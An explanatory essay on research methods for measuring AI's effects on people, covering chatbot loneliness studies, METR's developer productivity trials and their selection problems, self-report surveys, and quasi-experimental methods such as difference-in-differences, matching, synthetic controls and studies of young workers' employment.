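In medicine, a dose-response relationship means that changing the dose changes the outcome. Studies of AI often report a similar-looking pattern, in which people who used a chatbot more had better or worse results. Unless the researchers randomised how much people used it, the pattern may come from whatever made some people use it more.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomised whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or on any topic. They did not randomise how long people talked, and people's average use ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes a day.

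People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the study lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that lonely people talked more and stayed lonely. But events during the month could still explain the link. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone lonelier and lead them to talk to the chatbot more. The abstract correctly says that heavier use "correlated with" worse outcomes, but a heading in the results says that daily use "impacts" loneliness, which the design can't establish.

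Participants became less lonely on average over the four weeks. But every participant had a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

Differences in use complicate even the randomised part of the study. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, and people using text for 4.35. Among people who talked for the same length of time, Fang and colleagues found that those using either voice were less lonely than those using text. This comparison has the same weakness as comparing Penda visits of equal length, because someone who types for six minutes a day is keener than most of the text group, while someone who speaks to the engaging voice for six minutes is typical. A five-minute minimum would have caused a similar imbalance, since it would probably have excluded more of the text group. The sound comparison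 is between everyone assigned to voice and everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

A flat relationship between use and benefit is no easier to interpret. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) studied 107 people who had set goals with a chatbot. Those who talked for longer made hardly any more progress (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect). The researchers rightly say that this does not establish a dose-response relationship, but it doesn't show that longer conversations are useless either. As in the Active Site trial, people who were struggling may have used the chatbot more, and with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.28.

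Researchers have to assign a dose to measure its effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned these to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them every weekday for four weeks. People found the moderately relationship-seeking versions most appealing and grew most attached to them. Because assignment was random, the researchers can attribute these differences to the model's behaviour rather than to the kind of person who seeks out a warm chatbot.

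The four-week trial varied the model's warmth, not the amount of conversation. To study the effect of amount, Kirk and colleagues compared this trial with a separate one in which 1,506 people had only one conversation each. Both samples came from the same pool, which makes the comparison reasonable, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues randomised the amount of use by assigning people to go either one day or 14 days without AI. During the two weeks, loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (P = 0.028), and the 14-day group reported meeting more people in person. This is better evidence that using AI less can reduce loneliness than Fang and colleagues' correlation, though the effect is small and participants knew what they had given up. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for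 productivity, so the result doesn't confirm that long conversations with an expressive voice make people lonely. The trial also compared only two periods without AI, so it can't show whether halving daily use would help.

Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit was no larger for people who had used AI for more hours a day before the trial, but was larger for those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Long-standing users may differ from newer ones in age, work or friendships, so the larger benefit may not be an effect of years of use.

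### Which analysis suits which decision

A health service or employer that plans to offer a system to everyone needs the intention-to-treat effect, since some of its patients or staff will ignore the offer too. The estimate is a good guide only if take-up will be similar to that in the trial. If the employer in the invented trial expects 70% of staff to use the system, it could multiply the complier effect of 15 points by 0.7 and predict a gain of 10.5 points. That assumes the extra 30 users would gain as much as the first 40. Cui and colleagues caution managers against forecasting from early take-up, because use of Copilot grew so much during the trials. A company that pays for every seat also pays for people who never log in, but they add that the complier effect may be more relevant to a company that pays only for actual use.

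Someone who has already decided to use a system should look at the complier effect, because what she will gain doesn't depend on whether other people use it. But this effect is an average over everyone who took up the offer, including people who soon lost interest. If she plans to use the system every day, a trial that assigned daily use would be more informative.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends intention-to-treat as the primary analysis and the complier effect as a sensitivity check. That order suits a rollout, but in a study of misuse the complier effect deserves equal prominence. The two analyses estimate different quantities, so a large gap between them doesn't mean that either is unreliable. Suppose a company would restrict a model that raised attackers' success rate by 10 points or more. In the invented trial, the company would release the model if it relied on the intention-to-treat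 effect of 6 points, but restrict it if it relied on the complier effect of 15. The 60 volunteers who never opened the model lower the intention-to-treat effect, but they don't make an attacker who is set on using it any less dangerous.

Even the complier effect describes volunteers who opened the model because a researcher offered it, and reanalysing their data cannot show what a more persistent attacker would achieve. The company would do better to recruit people who already use AI heavily, pay them to keep working, and randomise them only after they have shown that they will. If nearly everyone offered the model then uses it seriously, the intention-to-treat and complier effects will be nearly the same, and the result will not depend on assuming that the offer affects performance only through use of the model.

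## What happens to the control group when people refuse to work without AI?

Recruiting people who already use AI heavily avoids the problem of volunteers who ignore the system. But a randomised trial must ask some of them to work without AI, and many software developers now refuse. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial of developers in early 2025 and began a larger one that August. So many developers avoided the control condition in the later trial that METR stopped trusting the result.

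### Sixteen developers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial of 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing a reported bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. If AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI but could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI.

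Randomising tasks instead of people is useful in a small trial because each developer works under both conditions, so one side can't end up with all the fast developers. Becker and colleagues also defined each task before assigning it to a condition. A developer with AI might split the same work into more pull requests, which would look like extra output in a study that counted pull requests.

They estimated the percentage change in time as

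(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. Since developers could leave the AI unused, this is an intention-to-treat effect.

Across 246 tasks, allowing developers to use AI made the work take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

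The result applies to experts working on code they knew well, with the tools of that spring. Fewer than half had used Cursor, the trial's main AI code editor, beforehand. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown and found evidence for five. They say that AI may still help in many other settings, and that later models could speed up these same developers.

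### The second attempt

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes another attempt at the experiment with newer tools, including AI agents. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
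|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first two rows don't establish that a slowdown turned into a speedup within a year, because both of the later intervals include zero and six of the original developers are missing from the second row. In February 2026 METR called the new data an unreliable signal. Its staff think, largely because of what participants told them, that developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but they regard the trial as only very weak evidence of how much more.

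### Who and what went missing

Some developers would not take part in the trial. METR found that a growing share did not want to do half their work without AI, even when they were paid and could choose the tasks. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If the developers who stay away are those who gain most from AI, the trial will understate the average benefit of AI.

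Others joined but held back some of their work. When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they withheld is unknown. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Withholding such tasks probably also makes AI look less useful than it is.

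Developers withhold tasks from the trial before random assignment, so the two groups stay comparable. But the trial now measures AI's effect only on the work developers are willing to do without it, and that share of their work shrinks as they come to rely on AI.

Unfinished tasks bias the comparison differently, because developers abandon them after learning whether they can use AI. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of all tasks take two hours either way, while the other half take ten hours by hand and five with AI. The true averages are 6 hours by hand and 3.5 with AI. If developers give up on every long task they have to do by hand, the control average falls to 2 hours and AI appears to slow people down. Becker and colleagues adjusted for how long developers expected each task to take, which would correct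 part of this error, but not the part due to tasks that turned out to be unexpectedly slow. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and withheld tasks.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Its staff believe that rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and that the pay cut contributed. The cut therefore probably added to the downward bias in the estimated benefit. It also makes the number of refusals a less reliable sign of how much the tools had improved.

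Agents also made time hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy. A developer might have two tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand, and finish both in 70 minutes by overlapping them with agents. If she records 60 minutes for each, because each was open for that long, the trial will show no saving even though she saved 50 minutes. But if she records only the time she spent typing instructions, and not the time she spent checking on the agents, the trial will exaggerate the saving.

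Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Time per task doesn't measure these differences. Taking the problems together, METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit of AI.

### How much could the withheld tasks matter?

In an invented example, developers have 100 tasks that would all take equally long by hand. They submit 70 of them, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and withhold 30 on which it saves 50%. The trial reports a saving of 5%, but the average over all their work is

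(0.7 × 5%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 18.5%

Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the 5% estimate more precise. If the withheld tasks were also twice as long as the others, as the hardest tasks to do by hand might be, AI would save about 26% of total working time.

The weak point in this argument is the figure of 50%. Developers withhold a task because they believe AI would save a lot of time on it, and in early 2025 developers' beliefs about AI were wrong by about 40 percentage points. The average depends on what AI would really have done to the 30 withheld tasks:

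| Effect of AI on the withheld tasks | Average saving over all 100 tasks | What the trial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 50% of the time | 18.5% | 5% |
| Saves 24%, as developers forecast in early 2025 | 10.7% | 5% |
| Saves 5%, like the submitted tasks | 5% | 5% |
| Adds 19%, as in the early-2025 result | −2.2% | 5% |

In the last row, the trial overstates the benefit, so the lower bound holds only if developers can tell, at least roughly, which tasks AI will speed up most.

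There is some evidence that developers can predict which tasks AI will speed up more. TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest, so even the tasks with large predicted savings showed fairly modest gains. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no confidence intervals.

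TFD also tried a rough adjustment, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these were near the top of the observed range. That gave a speedup of about 20%. As TFD says, this cannot truly correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing tasks, and the assumptions deliberately favoured a large effect. The adjustment is still a useful check on bigger claims, because anyone arguing from this trial that AI doubled developers' speed would have to assume that the missing tasks were very unlike even the best of the submitted ones.

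### Tasks that nobody would do by hand

Adding the withheld tasks back can also produce the wrong answer. A developer who refuses to spend 20 hours on a task that AI can do in two may never have done it without AI. In that case, she would have done other work or taken the time off instead, so AI has not saved her 18 hours.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three quantities that people often confuse. Uplift on old tasks is the time AI saves on the work someone would choose without it. Uplift on new tasks is the time AI saves on the work they choose when they have it. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth with AI than without it, given that they may choose different work in each case.

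METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half on pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and she still spends half her day on each.

| Set of tasks | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 4 documents and 4 pull requests | 8 | 6 | 33% |
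| New: 4 documents and 8 pull requests | 12 | 8 | 50% |

Suppose the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), so that she needs some of each. That value rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.66, which is between the two time-based figures. The range widens as AI improves. If a pull request took five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the same calculation would give increases of 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

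If a trial persuaded developers to submit every task they now do, its estimate would move towards the uplift on new tasks, which can far exceed the uplift in value. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would take by hand. The ordering of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR acknowledges that the order could reverse if people misjudge this, and the early-2025 developers misjudged it badly.

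### Other ways to run the comparison

The first alternative METR lists is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. People who would refuse to work without AI for several months may accept a few days. The regular ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' trial, for instance, accepted that they might lose AI assistants for two weeks. Better compliance would reduce every kind of selection in METR's trial, but a short trial has less room for the week-long projects on which agents might save the most time. It would also be expensive. At $150 an hour, the roughly 490 hours of work in the early-2025 trial come to about $74,000.

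Researchers could instead give everyone the same fixed tasks. Developers could then no longer withhold the tasks they dread, though they could still decline to join or give up halfway. But the researchers would be choosing the mix of work, and that choice can determine the result. In their Copilot trial, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a small web server. Becker and colleagues criticise this task because it is unlike most of what developers do and probably similar to much of the models' training data. They think this may have exaggerated the AI's benefit.

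Another option is to randomise developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. People with AI could then run several agents at once, as they normally would, and nobody would have to sort tasks by how painful they would be to do by hand. But METR expects more people to refuse, because they would risk a long stretch without AI. The trial would also lose statistical power because it would compare 57 developers, who differ greatly in speed, whereas the task-level design compared 800 tasks within the same developers. Company rollouts don't need volunteers but have other selection problems.

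Tests of AI agents working alone avoid the problem of refusals because they need no human control group, but they don't measure uplift. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A person using the agent would have to spend time fixing or discarding those changes.

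Researchers can also observe people at work without asking anyone to give up AI, but they then have to estimate what would have happened without it. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session by hand. Dividing that estimate by the time staff spent gave ratios from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

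The researcher treats these ratios as a soft upper bound. Transcripts leave out the work people do without AI, so their selection bias is the opposite of the trial's. Someone who works four times as fast with an agent for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The language model also tended to give longer estimates than people. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and found that 3.5 of them were work they would not have done without AI.

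The person with the highest ratio had more than two agents running at once on average, while the other six mostly had one. This suggests that trials which assign one small task at a time may miss a real benefit of agents, unless the extra work has little value. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used language models to estimate the human effort behind engineers' output. It likewise describes its result as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

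Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, relied on cruder evidence, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa combined this figure with standard economic models to argue that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is hard for outsiders to check. Other METR staff disagree with the conclusion.

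### Asking people what AI adds

A survey is the cheapest alternative, and people who refuse to work without AI can still answer it. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, May 2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about the value of respondents' work had median answers between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

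The gap fits the idea that people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI didn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the academic could claim to be working 3.9 times as fast, because (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9, though the website might add very little to the research.

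METR doubts even the answers about value. To answer, each person has to imagine the same month without AI, a kind of judgement that developers in the early-2025 trial got wrong just after finishing their tasks. The survey's median respondent later estimated that their work in March 2025 was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. March 2025 was in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown, though that trial involved different people and measured time rather than value.

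Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected for it.

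Other evidence gives reason to distrust self-reports. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found positive effects more often in developers' perceptions than in objective measurements. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey Anthropic used in a risk report, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The largest discrepancy appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while its models' benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These figures have different baselines, because staff already had earlier Claude models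 before that date. A company can also have bottlenecks that faster individual work doesn't remove. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the staff polls very weak evidence, both for this reason and because respondents put little effort into their answers.

METR does not appear to have run another developer trial since. There is none in its list of notes up to 16 November 2026 or in *Investigación*, a Spanish version of its research list that runs to late August.

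In the May survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR puts little weight on this figure because the question was hypothetical and the answers varied enormously. It suggests asking again and, with some probability, actually taking the tools away for a month. If researchers paid people the price they had named, those who lost access could serve as a control group. The people who depend most on AI would probably name prices that no study could afford, so they would still be missing from the control group, but researchers would know how many there were.

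## How can the effect be estimated when access was not assigned at random?

Researchers who can't persuade people to work without AI can study people who happen to lack it, or who received it later than their colleagues. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using these natural experiments and phased rollouts to avoid some of the difficulties of trials. These studies can follow thousands of people for years without asking anyone to give up AI. But because access isn't assigned at random, researchers have to argue that the comparison group shows what the users would have done without AI.

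### Three tempting comparisons

Comparing adopters with non-adopters risks selection bias. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, but developers decided for themselves when to start using the tools. Even before adopting them, early adopters had output nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers.

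Light users have the same tools and employer as heavy users, but comparing the two groups can still overstate or understate the benefit of AI. A busy month can raise both a developer's output and her use of AI, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Light users also gain something from AI, which makes it look less useful. If AI adds 5 features a month for heavy users and 2 for light users, and the groups would otherwise have done equally well, the comparison shows a benefit of 3 instead of 5. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the heaviest quarter of users pulled well ahead of the others after adopting AI. The researchers present this only as a description, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

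Comparing the same person's weeks of heavy and light AI use removes lasting differences between people, but other things that change from week to week can still bias the estimate. He et al. cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. But an engineer who spends a week in meetings will use less AI and write less code, regardless of how much the AI helps.

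A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. Pull requests per active developer at the company rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, but developers also had a public target to meet during those months. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

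### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Difference-in-differences uses one group's change over time to estimate what would have happened to another. Suppose a team that receives an AI assistant goes from 10 features a month to 14, while a team without it goes from 9 to 11. The estimate is

(14 − 10) − (11 − 9) = 2

The teams can start at different levels, because the method compares only their changes. It assumes that both teams would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, which is called the parallel trends assumption. If that holds, the first team would have reached 12 on its own, and the assistant added the other 2.

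Comparing the two groups' changes assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That can mean the same number or the same percentage, and when the groups start far apart, the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the team with the assistant goes from 30 features to 40 and the other team goes from 10 to 15. If both would have gained 5 features anyway, the assistant added 5. If both would have grown by 50%, the first team should have reached 45, so the assistant reduced its output by 5. He et al. analysed the logarithm of output, which assumes equal percentage growth.

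Researchers usually check whether the groups' outcomes followed parallel trends before one group got the tool. If they did, it is more believable that the trends would have stayed parallel without the tool, but some other change could still have arrived at the same time. A manager might give a team an AI assistant and an extra programmer in the same week, or a developer might resolve to work harder in the same month they start using AI. He et al. found flat trends before adoption, and found that extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the later gain.

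Spillovers can also distort the comparison. At this company, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If developers who didn't use AI lost coding time to reviewing their colleagues' AI-assisted work, their output was lower than it would have been if no one had used AI, and the method overstates the benefit.

### Why early adopters make bad controls

Companies often introduce a tool to one group after another, which researchers call a staggered rollout. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used the staggered rollout of an AI assistant to study its effect on customer support agents. According to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), the study covered 5,179 agents. The assistant helped newer and less-skilled agents most and did not significantly help the most skilled. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the average gain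 as about 14% more issues resolved per hour.

A rollout is more convincing when the company sets the dates for reasons unrelated to performance than when workers choose for themselves. The order still matters, because if a call centre gave the assistant to its newest agents first, the early results would come from the people who gain most.

A further problem arises when the benefit grows with practice. In this invented example, output would stay at 10 features a month without AI. The early team gets an assistant at the start of month 2 and the late team at the start of month 3. The assistant adds 2 features in a team's first month of use and 6 in its second.

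| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late team | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between months 1 and 2, the early team gains 2 and the late team gains nothing, so the estimate is 2, which is correct. Between months 2 and 3, the late team adopts and gains 2, but the early team gains 4 because it is still learning. Using the early team as the control therefore gives an estimate of −2, which wrongly implies that the assistant slowed the late team down. A standard regression with one number for the effect of adoption averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero.

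Newer methods use as controls only people who have not yet adopted the assistant. In the example, these methods keep the correct estimate of 2 and discard the −2. They can't estimate effects for month 3, because by then every team has the assistant. If a third team never adopted it and stayed at 10, the methods could also recover the gains of 6 and 2 in month 3. However, the later results depend heavily on people who adopt late or never, and those people may be unusual.

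He and colleagues had 451 adopters and 113 developers who never adopted, after leaving out anyone active for fewer than three months. Their estimate of the average change on adoption depends a good deal on the method:

| Method | Change in a developer's pull requests |
|---|---|
| Own earlier output, with one company-wide shift when the target was set | +42% |
| Own earlier output, allowing for a company-wide shift every month | +22% |
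| Borusyak's method, with only people yet to adopt as controls | +14% (P < 0.10) |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, also with only people yet to adopt | +18% (not significant) |

The researchers argue that the newer methods understate the benefit because they treat the steep company-wide rise in output in early 2026 as a general time trend, not an effect of AI. That may be right. Some supposed non-adopters may also have used AI tools that left no usage logs, which would also lead the methods to understate the benefit. But the estimates would also shrink if something other than AI had raised everyone's output.

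The first two figures may be too high for a different reason. He and colleagues counted a developer as using AI only in months when the logs recorded some use. A developer who was on holiday for most of a month might write little code and use no AI, and that month would count as evidence of what she produces without it.

Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the usage levels of April 2026. It comes from a model in which the gain grows with the amount of AI-written code a developer has accumulated. Adoption itself contributes about 12%, and accumulated use contributes most of the rest. Developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written code, so part of that relationship is mechanical, and He and colleagues trust its direction more than its size. The evidence that AI raised output at this company is fairly good, but the 46% figure is much less certain. The company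 had also placed no limits on AI spending, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### Matching users with similar non-users

Matching pairs each user with one or more non-users who looked similar beforehand. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines matching with a comparison over time for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It estimates that autocomplete tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by 40%, and that the cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

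The gains were smaller for finished software than for commits. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that releases rose by only 30%. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. They suggest that people have become the bottleneck because they still have to do the work that AI doesn't speed up. A study that measured only commits would have given a very different impression of what AI adds.

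Matching people on past activity cannot balance the groups on things the researchers don't observe, such as people's plans. A developer may sign up for a coding agent because she is about to start a big project. Her commits would have risen even without the agent, while a colleague with the same history but no new project would not have made more commits.

Matching also requires overlap, which means that for every kind of user there must be some similar non-users. Suppose a firm has 100 adopters and 100 non-adopters, and researchers sort them by their output before the AI tool arrived:

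| Earlier output | Adopters | Non-adopters | True effect on an adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 60 | 1 feature |
| Middle | 40 | 40 | 2 features |
| High | 40 | 0 | 6 features |

The average effect on all 100 adopters is 3.4 features. But there are no similar non-adopters to compare with the 40 high-output adopters, because everyone like them adopted. If the researchers drop these 40 people, which is called trimming, the average effect on the remaining 60 is about 1.7. That number is correct for those 60, but it is half the average for all adopters. A reader who saw only the 1.7 might conclude that the tool helps less than it does, because the estimate leaves out the people it helped most.

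Weighting uses everyone with a counterpart instead of forming pairs. To make the non-adopters resemble the adopters, researchers weight each non-adopter by

p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the share of similar people who adopted. In the low-output group p is 0.25, so each of the 60 non-adopters counts as a third of a person, and together they stand for the 20 adopters. In the middle group p is 0.5 and each non-adopter counts once. If 95% of a group had adopted, each remaining non-adopter would count as 19 people, and one odd month in that person's life could move the whole estimate. In the high-output group p is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

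Researchers can keep the high-output adopters by extending the pattern from the other two groups, but this means guessing what such people would have done without AI. Trimming them from the sample is more honest, provided that the researchers describe whom they removed and do not call the result the effect on adopters. Removing people can even change whether the estimated effect is positive or negative. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, researchers sorted customer service agents into five groups. AI use shortened response times by about 12% in the first group and lengthened them by about 9% in the fifth.

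### Synthetic controls and holdout groups

Sometimes only one office or country gets an AI system, and no other place closely resembles it. The comparison can then be a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several places without the system. Researchers choose the weights so that the average tracks outcomes in that office or country before it got the system.

Suppose a call centre in Leeds resolves 20 issues per agent per day in one year and 22 in the next. Cardiff resolves 16 and then 18, and Glasgow resolves 24 and then 26. The average of Cardiff and Glasgow is 20 and then 22, the same as Leeds. Leeds then gets an AI assistant and rises to 30, while Cardiff rises to 20 and Glasgow to 30. Their average is now 25, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 5 more issues per agent per day.

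Two years of agreement could be a coincidence, so researchers need a longer history. They also run the same analysis on places that never got the assistant. If many of those places show gaps of 5 too, the gap in Leeds is weak evidence that the assistant had an effect. The method has its own overlap problem, since no average of Cardiff and Glasgow could match a call centre that resolved 40 issues a day. It also requires comparison places without the AI being studied, which is feasible for one company's assistant but much harder for chatbots that became available in most countries at about the same time.

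A company that is about to launch a feature can estimate its effect better by withholding it from a small random group of users, called a holdout group. This gives the company the advantages of a randomised trial while nearly everyone gets the feature. The company can also use the holdout group to check whether a benefit lasts. In the Copilot rollout at the electronics manufacturer that Cui and colleagues studied, the comparison ended once every team had access. Making a few randomly chosen teams wait another year would have extended the comparison.

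Small holdouts are imprecise. With 10,000 users, a 5% holdout gives a confidence interval about 2.3 times as wide as an even split would. Managers may also give the feature to people in the holdout who complain, and those are likely to be the people who want it most. Researchers should keep counting them in the holdout group, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. People in the holdout may also use another company's AI, in which case the comparison measures what this feature adds to the alternatives rather than the effect of having AI at all.

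### Young workers in AI-exposed occupations

Nobody can withhold AI from a random half of a country's occupations, so economists who study jobs have to choose a comparison. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

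Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The differences between occupations were much smaller for workers over 25, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

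This is a difference-in-differences calculation in percentages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer it to their earlier, more elaborate estimates because it requires no modelling choices. They stress that it describes a gap but does not show that AI caused it. Treating the gap as AI's effect would require the very large assumption that, without AI, young software developers and customer service agents would have fared like young builders, cleaners and care workers.

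Young people's employment in the most and least exposed occupations had not moved in parallel before late 2022. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed in the early pandemic, then fell back to its old relative level by late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a mere return to normal should have stopped there, but the gap kept widening for more than three years. That is a good argument against the idea that a pandemic boom was simply ending, though it doesn't rule out a different lasting change that began at about the same time.

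The comparison group may also have gained workers that the exposed group lost. Suppose each group has 100 young workers, and five people who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The exposed group falls to 95 and the comparison group rises to 105, so the exposed group is 9.5% smaller even though total employment is unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that movement into less exposed occupations did not fully offset the decline, but they also worry that workers may have moved to firms outside their sample.

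National data give some reason for that worry. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, both showing a gap of more than 20 points. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain part of the difference in other sectors.

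### Which occupations belong in the comparison

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that research of this kind has mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. Firms may find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, and so hire experienced people instead. The occupations that went remote are largely the ones exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

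An invented example shows why the comparison occupations matter so much. Suppose that the share of new hires who are juniors has fallen by these amounts:

| | Little remote work | Much remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI exposure | Carpenters: 2 points | Family therapists: 8 points |
| High AI exposure | Bank tellers: 4 points | Software developers: 10 points |

The 8-point gap between developers and carpenters reflects remote work as well as AI, so a researcher who compares only these two groups might attribute too much of it to AI. Comparing developers with therapists, who also work remotely, leaves 2 points for AI. Comparing tellers with carpenters, neither of whom work remotely, also gives 2 points, so remote work accounts for the other 6. If the figures for tellers and therapists were swapped, AI would account for 6 points and remote work for 2, but the gap between developers and carpenters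 would still be 8.

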